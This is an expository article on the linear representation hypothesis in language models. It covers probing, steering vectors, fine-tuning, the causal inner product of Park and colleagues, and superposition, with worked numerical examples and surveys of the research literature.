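# The linear representation hypothesis in language models, and what it leaves open about fine-tuning

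## Activations, directions and fine-tuning: the background

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many properties of the input, such as its language or its author's mood, correspond to directions in the space of those lists. Moving the numbers a little way along one of these directions should then make the model continue as though the text were more French or more cheerful. Researchers rely on this both to identify which properties of the input a model has represented and to change its output while it runs.

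The hypothesis describes a model whose weights (the numbers that training sets) are held fixed. Most of the models that the public uses, however, have gone through further rounds of training after the first, and the hypothesis does not cover how those rounds affect the directions.

### From text to vectors

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. A vector is an ordered list of numbers and can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point. Each vector then passes through alternating attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process each token's vector separately. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language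 Models*, illustrate this with the word "bank". Its embedding is the same in every text, but nearby words such as "mud" and "fish" move the vector towards the riverbank meaning and away from the financial one.

No layer replaces the vector. Each one reads from it through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After layer l, the vector at a given token is

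h = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer l

and its value for a particular input, layer and token is an activation. Whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The vectors are long: Elhage and colleagues give a range from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models both use 2,880, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

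After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a prediction. It has a further vector u for every token in its vocabulary, and it scores each token by the dot product of u with the final activation (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries). The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

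Researchers speak of directions, and not simply of the 2,880 individual numbers, partly because of an argument from Elhage and colleagues that no single coordinate should be special. One could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, and get a model with identical behaviour. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a later study from Anthropic, found that the coordinates of trained models are not arbitrary, and provisionally attributed this to a quirk of Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights. Even so, a concept can lie along any direction, so the tools for finding one have to search all of them.

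### Dot products, projections and angles

In a two-dimensional example, the activation is h = (3, 4) and the direction is d = (0.8, 0.6), scaled to length 1. Their dot product is 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. Because d has length 1, this is also the projection of h onto d, or how far h extends along d. The length of h is 5, so dividing the dot product by both lengths gives a cosine of 4.8 / (5 × 1) = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees between h and d. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 the opposite direction.

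Adding 2d to h gives (4.6, 5.2), whose projection onto d is 6.8, exactly 2 more than before. The projection onto the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8) is still 1.4. This arithmetic is why one might hope to change one concept without changing the others, but it works perfectly only when the concepts' directions are perpendicular.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. In 2,880 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 1/√2880, or 0.02, in size, which puts them within a degree or so of a right angle. A cosine of 0.2 (an angle of 78 degrees) may look small, but it is ten times what chance would typically produce there. Because a high-dimensional space has room for so many nearly perpendicular directions, a model can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

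### Where the idea came from

Researchers first noticed directions in word vectors, which are simpler than activations because each word has one fixed vector. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the vectors that a neural language model had learned for its input words and found that word pairs with the same relation tend to differ by a similar offset. When they subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and added the vector for "woman", the result was very close to the vector for "queen". They used the same method to correctly answer almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions.

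In the same year, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, built a larger test with 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. To find the word that stands to "small" as "biggest" stands to "big", they computed biggest − big + small and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. Only exact matches counted as correct, so synonyms were marked wrong. Their skip-gram model, which learns word vectors by predicting a word's neighbours in the sentence, correctly answered 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions.

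That procedure excludes the three words in the question from the search, which can make the results misleading. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) gives the example of "scream" and "screaming", whose vectors are so similar that adding the offset between them to a third word's vector hardly changes it. Because the third word is excluded, the search then returns its nearest neighbour. If that happens to be the right answer, the test counts a success whether or not the offsets are consistent. The results also depended on the questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, another set of word vectors, reached 75% on one analogy test and fell below 30% on a larger one. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) agreed that the standard test is flawed, but its two replacement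 metrics still showed linguistic regularities in several popular sets of word vectors. The early result was therefore real, though the regularities are less consistent than the king-and-queen example suggests.

The idea returned with large language models. Lee and colleagues credit *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, with popularizing the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". They searched for new papers using the phrase and found 2 in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Its meaning remained imprecise, however. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, the statistician Victor Veitch called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and set out to establish what it means.

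### Finding a direction and using it

An activation at the word "king" depends on everything that came before it, so subtracting one word's vector from another's no longer isolates a concept. Researchers usually deal with this by averaging. In the difference-of-means method, they run the model on examples with and without a property, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the average for examples without the property from the average for examples with it. Suppose the average activation is (5, 4) for French texts and (1, 1) for English texts. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6), the direction d from the earlier example. The French average has a projection of 6.4 onto d and the English average 1.4, so researchers can classify a new text by whether its projection is above or below the midpoint, 3.9.

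The choice of examples matters. If all the French texts were recipes and all the English ones contracts, the difference would reflect the type of document as well as the language. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) uses multiple-choice questions and randomises whether "A" or "B" marks the answer that shows the behaviour, since otherwise the vector might encode little more than the letter.

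A linear probe's vector, w, comes from training. The probe computes w · h + b and converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The term goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who used such classifiers to study what the intermediate layers of a network contribute. Training can produce any vector that separates the two classes, and that vector need not be the difference of their means.

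Steering uses a concept's vector to intervene on the model. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h at some layer with h + αv, where v is the concept's vector and α sets the strength. Adding 5d to the average English activation (1, 1) gives the French average (5, 4), and a negative α pushes the opposite way. Steering methods differ mostly in detail. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes them, Activation Addition takes v from a single pair of contrasting prompts and adds it at one token, whereas Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every token the model generates. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses one vector at layer 20 of a model both to measure a trait, by projecting activations onto the vector, and to test whether adding multiples of it changes how the model plays, for instance how much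 money it shares in the Dictator Game.

A vector that detects a concept well can be poor at steering a model toward it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. It measured detection by AUC, the probability that a method scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. The probe averaged 0.940 and difference of means 0.942. For steering, a second language model graded the output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the overall score combined these grades so that failure on any one lowered it. Difference of means scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098. Both scores were low, and increasing the steering strength made every method worse at following instructions.

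Unlike both of these techniques, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need someone to name the concept beforehand. Researchers train this separate network to reproduce a layer's activations through a much wider hidden layer, with a penalty that keeps most hidden units at zero on any given input. The network represents each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, and researchers label a direction by looking at the texts on which its unit is most active. Researchers disagree about how useful these directions are. In *AxBench*, they did worse than difference of means at both detection and steering, but a reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), maintains that sparse autoencoders can outperform the simple baselines.

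### Training the same weights further

Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so removing the added vector restores the original model. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing to train an already trained model, called the base model, on new data. At each step, an algorithm computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The fine-tuned model has the same architecture as the base model but different weights.

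A full update can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 2,880 by 2,880 matrix, a full update adjusts about 8.3 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction adjusts 46,080, or roughly 0.6% as many. The rank-8 correction depends on at most eight directions in the matrix's input and changes its output along at most eight. That limit applies to each matrix separately. Developers usually fit adapters to many layers, and the nonlinear steps between them can spread their effects across more directions, so a low-rank change in the weights does not guarantee that activations move along only a few fixed directions.

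Fine-tuning methods also differ in what they optimise. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the original training objective, raising the probability of each next token, but applies it to example responses that the developer wants the model to imitate. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. One common variant, GRPO, compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering vectors to vary the responses during GRPO training, so that the change in behaviour persists in the weights.

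Wu and colleagues also evaluated fine-tuning on their steering test, using 72 example responses per concept. LoRA scored 0.615, and full fine-tuning, which limited resources restricted to the smaller model and 20 concepts, scored 0.676. Both scored well above difference of means, but asking for the concept in the prompt did better still, at 0.894. The training loss depended only on the text of the responses, and nobody supplied a direction. The scores don't show whether the fine-tuned models came to write about a concept by moving their activations along the direction that difference of means had found or by some other route.

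One would have to compare the models' internals, starting with the activation shift, which is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's at the same layer and token of the same input. Steering shifts the activation at the layer where it is applied by αv, a vector chosen in advance. After fine-tuning, the shift can vary between inputs, and the layers that take the activation as input may also have changed.

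A vector found in the base model is still a list of 2,880 numbers, so a researcher can take its dot product with the fine-tuned model's activations, but the result may no longer mean "French". Lee and colleagues warn that evidence for the hypothesis in one model does not guarantee it in another trained on different data. It is unclear how far this warning applies to a fine-tuned model, which is a different model but began with the same weights. Researchers have started to study this. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) tests whether one direction separates reasoning tasks from factual recall and still does so after a training intervention. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) maps directions for personality traits and leaves to future work whether those directions still represent the same traits after fine-tuning. Even if a model's concepts are directions now, it remains open what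 that implies about those directions after more training.

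## The three meanings of "linear representation"

A researcher who says that a model represents French as a direction could mean any of three things. One is that the vector of each English word differs from that of its French translation by roughly the same offset. Another is that a linear probe can predict from the activation whether the model is about to write French. The third is that adding a particular vector to the activation switches the output to French and changes nothing else. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call these the subspace, measurement and intervention notions of linear representation.

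In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch pointed out that the three meanings have no obvious connection. For example, if a probe's French training texts are mostly about men, the probe may still predict the language well on similar texts, but adding its vector to an activation could also change the gender of the people in the output.

Park and colleagues proved that the three notions agree under certain conditions, but people usually apply the hypothesis much more broadly than those conditions allow.

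### Concepts as pairs of words

In these proofs, a concept is a property of the output that could change on its own. It has two ordered values, such as male→female. Park and colleagues use the term "counterfactual pair" for two words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress". They assume that the word alone determines the concept's value, so "king" always counts as male.

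Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Male→female and English→French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not separable because no word can be in both French and Russian.

The model itself enters the proofs only through its last step, the softmax:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the final activation for the text x, and γ(y) is the output vector for the token y, written u in the previous section. Park and colleagues call λ(x) an embedding, although it comes from the end of the network rather than the initial lookup, and they call γ(y) an unembedding. A concept can therefore have a direction in either the embedding space or the unembedding space.

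The unembedding direction for the male-to-female concept, γ_W, comes from differences between word vectors. If it exists, γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all other male-to-female offsets are positive multiples of γ_W. The multiples have to be positive because a negative one would point from female to male, as the offset from "queen" to "king" does.

The embedding direction, λ_W, is defined using pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England, " and "She is the monarch of England, ". These two should lead the model to predict different genders in what follows but the same language, tense and so on. If λ_W exists, the difference between the final activations for any such pair is a positive multiple of it.

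### Reading a concept and changing it

The theorem about measurement follows from the softmax in two lines. The probabilities of "queen" and "king" have the same denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other, so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · γ(queen) − λ · γ(king) = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ · γ_W

with α a positive number that depends on the pair. In words, once we know that the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are a linear function of the activation, and the unembedding direction supplies the coefficients. For "roi" and "reine", α may be different but the direction is the same. So γ_W works as a linear probe that nobody had to train. It also avoids the problem with the French texts about men, because it comes from word pairs and not from a collection of texts with accidental correlations.

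The theorem about intervention uses the embedding direction, λ_W. Adding cλ_W to the activation raises the odds of "queen" over "king" as c grows, but does not change the odds of "roi" over "king". This is because λ_W has a positive dot product with the unembedding direction of its own concept and a zero dot product with the unembedding direction of every causally separable concept.

A made-up model with two-dimensional vectors and a four-word vocabulary shows how the two directions can differ. The example starts from the activation λ = (−1, 0).

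| Word | Output vector γ | Score at the start | Score after adding 2 × (1, −1) | Score after adding 2 × (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (2, 0) | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| roi | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| reine | (3, 1) | −3 | 1 | 3 |

The offset for male→female is (2, 0) in both languages, and the offset for English→French is (1, 1) for both genders. Initially, the model gives a female word a probability of 12% and a French word 27%. To change only the gender, we need a vector whose dot product is positive with (2, 0) and zero with (1, 1), such as (1, −1). Adding this vector twice raises the probability of a female word to 88% and leaves the probability of a French word at 27%. Adding the unembedding direction (1, 0) twice also raises the probability of a female word to 88%, but it raises the probability of a French word to 73%.

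So the vector used to detect gender in this model is the wrong one for changing it. In Wu and colleagues' steering test, the probes detected concepts well but steered poorly, which is at least consistent with this.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) reduces the intervention notion to two conditions that must hold for every activation and every positive step along the direction. The step must make the concept more likely (activation) and leave the probability of every causally separable concept unchanged (selectivity). If a vector meets both conditions, so does any positive multiple of it, so the definition specifies a direction but not what step length corresponds to "a little more French".

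### Why training does not fix the angles

In the four-word model, the unembedding directions for gender and French are 45 degrees apart. Park and colleagues show that the training objective doesn't determine this angle, so the angle alone doesn't show that the model treats the two concepts as related.

Take any invertible matrix A. Replace every output vector γ with Aγ and every final activation λ with A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Each score is then

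(A⁻ᵀλ) · (Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λ · γ

which is what it was before. All the output probabilities stay the same, and so does the loss, since it depends on the vectors only through those probabilities. (One can also add a fixed vector to every γ. That changes all the scores for a given text by the same amount, and the softmax cancels it.)

In the example, let A send (a, b) to (a − b, b). The gender offset stays at (2, 0) and the French offset becomes (0, 1), so the two are now at right angles. The activation (−1, 0) becomes (−1, −1), and the scores are still 0, −2, −1 and −3, so no one could distinguish the two models by their outputs alone.

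This freedom is wider than the freedom to rotate the residual stream, because A can also stretch and shear, which changes angles. The training objective therefore does not determine the cosine between two concepts' unembedding directions, and the same freedom exists when fine-tuning starts. A does not change the dot product between an embedding direction and an unembedding direction, because it cancels there as it does in the scores. The effect of steering on the output therefore does not depend on the choice of A, unlike the 45-degree angle.

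### An inner product chosen for its meaning

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors into a number, and it defines what counts as a right angle. Each has the form γᵀMγ′, where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix, and the ordinary dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix. Training doesn't single out one inner product, so Park and colleagues use the meanings of concepts to choose. They define a causal inner product as one under which the vectors for any two causally separable concepts are at right angles.

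Such a rule also relates the two directions of a concept. If M gives a causal inner product, then Mγ_W has a dot product of zero with the unembedding direction of every separable concept and a positive dot product with γ_W, which are the properties λ_W needs. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, Mγ_W points along λ_W, so one can turn a list of word pairs into a steering vector. This is useful because pairs of texts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find.

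To find M without cataloguing thousands of concepts, Park and colleagues add an assumption about the vocabulary. If you draw a token at random and learn that it is French, you learn almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption concerns a random entry in the vocabulary, not a random word in running text, where the two could easily be correlated. It leads to a closed form:

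⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which measures how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. The steering vector is λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. For the four words above, the covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying the inverse by the gender offset (2, 0) gives (2, −2), which points along the vector (1, −1) that we found by hand. The inner product of the gender and French offsets is zero.

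Unlike the dot product, this rule gives the same result whichever A we apply. The covariance matrix of the transformed vectors is A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and its inverse cancels the effect of A on both sides. We can also compute the rule by "whitening" the space (rescaling it until the output vectors spread equally in all directions) and then taking the ordinary dot product.

The derivation has some weaknesses. Requiring right angles doesn't fully determine M, because it leaves d numbers free in a space of d dimensions. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and say they have no principle for preferring that choice. The theorem also assumes that the model has d mutually separable concepts whose directions span the space. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, that is many more concepts than anyone has listed. The rule does have some independent support. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder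 Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a model's output vectors and found that they produced meaningful features only if the vectors were whitened first.

### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They used 27 concepts. Twenty-two came from a standard set of word analogies and covered relations such as verb to past tense or country to capital, four were pairs of languages, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. They used only words that the model stores as a single token, which excluded "princess" because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess". That left between 4 and 63 word pairs per concept, with 11 for male→female.

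For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction by averaging the offsets of all the other pairs, then projected the held-out pair's offset onto it using the causal inner product. They compared these projections with those of 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the held-out pairs lined up with the direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was thing→part, as in "bus" and "seats". Seats relate to a bus quite differently from how petals relate to a flower, so perhaps these pairs shouldn't be expected to have a common offset. For the other 26, the result supports an approximate version of the definition, in which the offsets share a general direction but are not parallel.

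The directions for most pairs of concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The exceptions mostly made sense. The ten verb-form concepts overlapped with one another, and so did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French→Spanish, possibly because French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals while German capitalises all its nouns.

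These right angles are weaker evidence than they look. The ordinary dot product did nearly as well on LLaMA-2, which surprised Park and colleagues. They suggest that the initial weights or a side effect of training may be responsible. The dot product did do worse in some cases, such as by making word frequency overlap with many unrelated concepts, and on Google's Gemma-2B it failed to reflect meaning at all while the causal inner product still worked. Lee and colleagues report a more basic problem from later work by Satvik Golechha and co-authors. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and whitening can make vectors nearly perpendicular even when no separable concepts are involved.

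The measurement and intervention tests are harder to pass by accident. Park and colleagues computed a French→Spanish direction from pairs of words, then applied it to the model's activations on passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias. The direction separated the two languages, although it had never been fitted to passages. The male→female direction did not separate them.

To test steering, they took 15 prompts for which the model's most likely next word was "king" and added the male→female vector, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, at increasing strengths. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while those of "King" over "king" hardly changed, as the theorem predicts for a separable concept like capitalisation. After "Long live the", the most likely word changed from "king" to "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and to "queen" at 0.2. At 0.4, the five most likely words were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman"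 and "women".

The theorem covers only the odds between paired words, so it doesn't guarantee that the paired word will be the most likely next word overall. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the same intervention made "woman" the top prediction, not "queen".

### Earlier layers and longer concepts

All of this concerns the final layer, because the proofs start from the fact that the log-odds of two words are linear in the last activation. At an earlier layer, more attention layers and perceptrons come between the activation and the scores, so the relation may not be linear. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future work.

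Other researchers have sometimes gone beyond that limit. Lee and colleagues object to papers that cite the theorems to justify work on intermediate layers. They point out that the theory is about the final layer, but in experiments, probes and steering usually work best somewhere in the middle layers. Nobody has a settled explanation for this mismatch.

Lee and colleagues link measurement and intervention at any layer, but only through the arithmetic of projections. Adding a multiple of v to an activation changes its dot product with v by a predictable amount, and this is true of every vector v, including a random one. This shows that the measurement will change, but not whether the rest of the network will respond.

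The reliance on word pairs is just as restrictive. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that truthfulness has no such pairs, since no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. They add that even "king" and "queen" are ambiguous, because the pair could equally illustrate a change from male to female, from words starting with k to words starting with q, or from one playing card to the next.

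Nguyen and Leng's alternative uses activations on contrasting prompts. In its simplest form, it scales each difference between two activations to length 1 and adds up the results, so that a few unusually large differences can't dominate, as they might in a plain difference of means. The method applies to truthfulness and to any layer. But Nguyen and Leng define a concept as a unit vector, so they assume that a concept is a direction, which Park and colleagues tried to test with held-out pairs. Nguyen and Leng's experiments can show that the resulting vectors are useful, which is not quite the same as showing that this assumption is true.

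### Some features, most features or all of them

People also disagree about how many features the hypothesis covers. Lee and colleagues distinguish the strong claim that every feature a network uses has a linear direction from the weak claim that some do. The usual slogan, that networks represent features as directions, could mean either.

The strong version has few open defenders now. According to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, the hypothesis historically claimed that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines and that a model's state is a sparse sum of them. The paper disputes the first claim. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) goes further and calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The claim it rejects requires the directions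 to be universal, scalable and disentangled from each other as well as linear. The same paper accepts that directions approximate some features well, and that moving further along them often strengthens the feature over a useful range.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, takes an intermediate position. It says networks "frequently" represent high-level features as directions, and treats the hypothesis as a simplification that is useful in many contexts but has known exceptions.

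In practice, most researchers rely on the weak version, that some features are linear. One good example is enough to support it, but it is almost impossible to refute. As Lee and colleagues observe, if a feature turns out not to be linear, a defender can always reply that it wasn't one of the "some". They doubt that such a claim should be called a hypothesis. The weak version also gives little help to someone probing for a new concept, because finding that sentiment is linear in a model doesn't show that deception is. The strong version would justify that inference, but there are counterexamples to it.

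"Linear" can also have a stricter meaning. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds no consensus on the correct formulation of the hypothesis and contrasts "features are directions" with linearity in the mathematical sense. In that sense, the representation of two features together is the sum of their separate representations, and a feature that is twice as strong has a representation twice as long. A model might store the month as a point on a circle, with each of the point's two coordinates along its own direction. A probe could read either coordinate, but doubling one would not represent March twice as strongly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes a different distinction, between representing features linearly and being able to read them out linearly.

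### One model and one set of inputs

Lee and colleagues respond to the problem with the weak version by making the claim about one feature at a time. They propose that a testable statement must specify the model, the layer (or other location), the feature, the distribution of inputs, and whether the claim is about formation or use. A feature is linearly represented if, for some linear map W and offset b, Wh + b predicts it from the activation h with an average error over those inputs below a stated tolerance. The model uses that representation if a specified intervention on the activation produces the corresponding change in the model's output.

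For example, one could claim that a linear classifier at the last layer of LLaMA-2 7B can tell French from Spanish Wikipedia passages with at most 2% error. This claim is falsifiable, as Lee and colleagues want a hypothesis to be. It doesn't cover slang, other layers or LLaMA-3.

We need to specify the feature as carefully as the model, because two studies can use the same name for different features. Park and colleagues studied gender as the difference between words like "king" and "queen", while Anthropic's researchers, working on Claude 3 Sonnet, studied gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". We can infer little about one of these features from a direction that represents the other.

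Every version of the hypothesis describes a single model with fixed weights. The theorems of Park and colleagues cover all texts and all causally separable concepts, but they assume a fixed function λ and a fixed set of output vectors γ. The strong version generalises over the features of one model, not over training steps. Fine-tuning changes λ and often γ, so a claim about the base model has to be tested again on the fine-tuned model. It may well hold for both, but the W and b that satisfy it may differ between them.

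## Storing a feature and reading it are different claims

Lee and colleagues' definition of a linearly represented feature covers how the feature is read from the activation, but not how the model stored it there. When a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, a feature stored along a direction cannot always be read back along that direction.

### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why a model would represent more features than it has dimensions. Text has far more useful properties than a layer has dimensions, and most of them are absent most of the time. Few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example, so a dimension reserved for him would almost always be unused. A model can instead assign features to nearly perpendicular directions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because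 these directions aren't exactly perpendicular, each active feature makes others look slightly active too, which is called interference.

To demonstrate superposition, they trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the feature values, each column of W is the vector for one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, and their vectors formed a pentagon.

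This depends on features being rare. If five features are represented by vectors of length 1 in a regular pentagon, neighbours have a dot product of 0.31 and the other pairs −0.81. When one feature is active with value 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31s. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both active, their sum points along the vector between them. The absent feature on that vector then reads 0.62 and the two active ones 0.19 each, so any threshold that keeps the active features also keeps the absent one. If each feature is independently absent 90% of the time, only about 8% of inputs have two or more active features, so such mistakes are rare enough to be worth the extra capacity.

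Actual language models also seem to store more features than they have dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that models must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, plus more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. They found strong superposition in four families of open models, meaning that the models represent all their features with some overlap instead of representing only the most frequent ones.

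### Representation vectors and probe vectors

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation says that the activation f is a weighted sum,

f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ = Az

where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its representation vector, the vector that the feature adds when it is present. Linear accessibility says that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with f comes within a small error ε of zᵢ.

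People often treat the two claims as one. Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", because a neuron in the next layer can select one in a single step. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for routinely confusing linear representation with linear accessibility, which is a much stronger claim.

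To see how the claims come apart, substitute the sum for f into the probe's reading:

bᵢ · f = bᵢ · (z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ) = z₁(bᵢ · a₁) + … + zₘ(bᵢ · aₘ)

We want this to equal zᵢ, so bᵢ · aᵢ should be 1 and every other dot product bᵢ · aⱼ should be 0. Otherwise, when feature j is present, it interferes with the reading of feature i, inflating it if bᵢ · aⱼ is positive and deflating it if bᵢ · aⱼ is negative. The probe for one feature therefore depends on the representation vectors of all the others, and fine-tuning can make it less accurate by changing the direction of any of them.

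The formula contains no dot products between two representation vectors, so those products don't have to be zero. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of two features, "cat" and "happy". For a numerical example, let a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. The probe for "cat" must have a dot product of 1 with a_cat and 0 with a_happy, so b_cat = (1, −0.75). Similarly, b_happy = (0, 1.25).

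A text with a "cat" value of 2 and a "happy" value of 1 has the activation 2 × (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The "cat" probe gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 and the "happy" probe gives 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, which are the correct values. If we used the representation vectors as probes instead, we would get 2.6 for "cat" and 2.2 for "happy", because each picks up part of the other feature.

Steering needs the other vector, a_cat, as it did for gender in the four-word model. Adding a_cat to the activation raises the "cat" reading by 1 and doesn't change the "happy" reading, whereas adding b_cat also lowers the "happy" reading by 0.94.

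With two features in two dimensions, perfect probes exist as long as the representation vectors don't lie along the same line. Adding a third feature in the plane usually makes this impossible, since b_cat would have to be perpendicular to two vectors that point different ways. More generally, perfect reading requires BᵀA, the matrix of all the dot products, to be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But BᵀA has rank at most d, the number of dimensions, so some interference is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions, and the question is how small it can be.

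### How many dimensions reading takes

The number of dimensions needed depends on k, the largest number of features that can be active at once. If we allow non-linear decoding, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. One suitable method finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values that would produce the observed activation. For a well-chosen A, this method recovers the true feature values exactly.

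Linear decoding is more expensive. Garg and colleagues prove that it needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, whichever representation and probe vectors one chooses, and that k² log m is enough. Here are the formulas for a million features, using natural logarithms and leaving out the constants:

| Decoding | Formula | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, sufficient | k log(m/k) | 115 | 921 |
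| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 | 20,000 |
| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | 1,382 | 138,155 |

Increasing the number of active features tenfold raises the non-linear figure eightfold and the two linear figures by factors of 40 and 100. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the values for k = 100 to argue that a typical layer, with 4,096 dimensions, has more than enough dimensions for non-linear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

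The missing constants make that comparison unreliable. The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough actually uses about 4k² log m / ε². If we tolerate an error ε of 0.5, this is 16 times the last row of the table, or about 22,000 dimensions for k = 10 and 2.2 million for k = 100. The second figure is higher than necessary, since a million dimensions would be enough to give every feature its own. The table shows how the requirements grow, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular model has enough dimensions.

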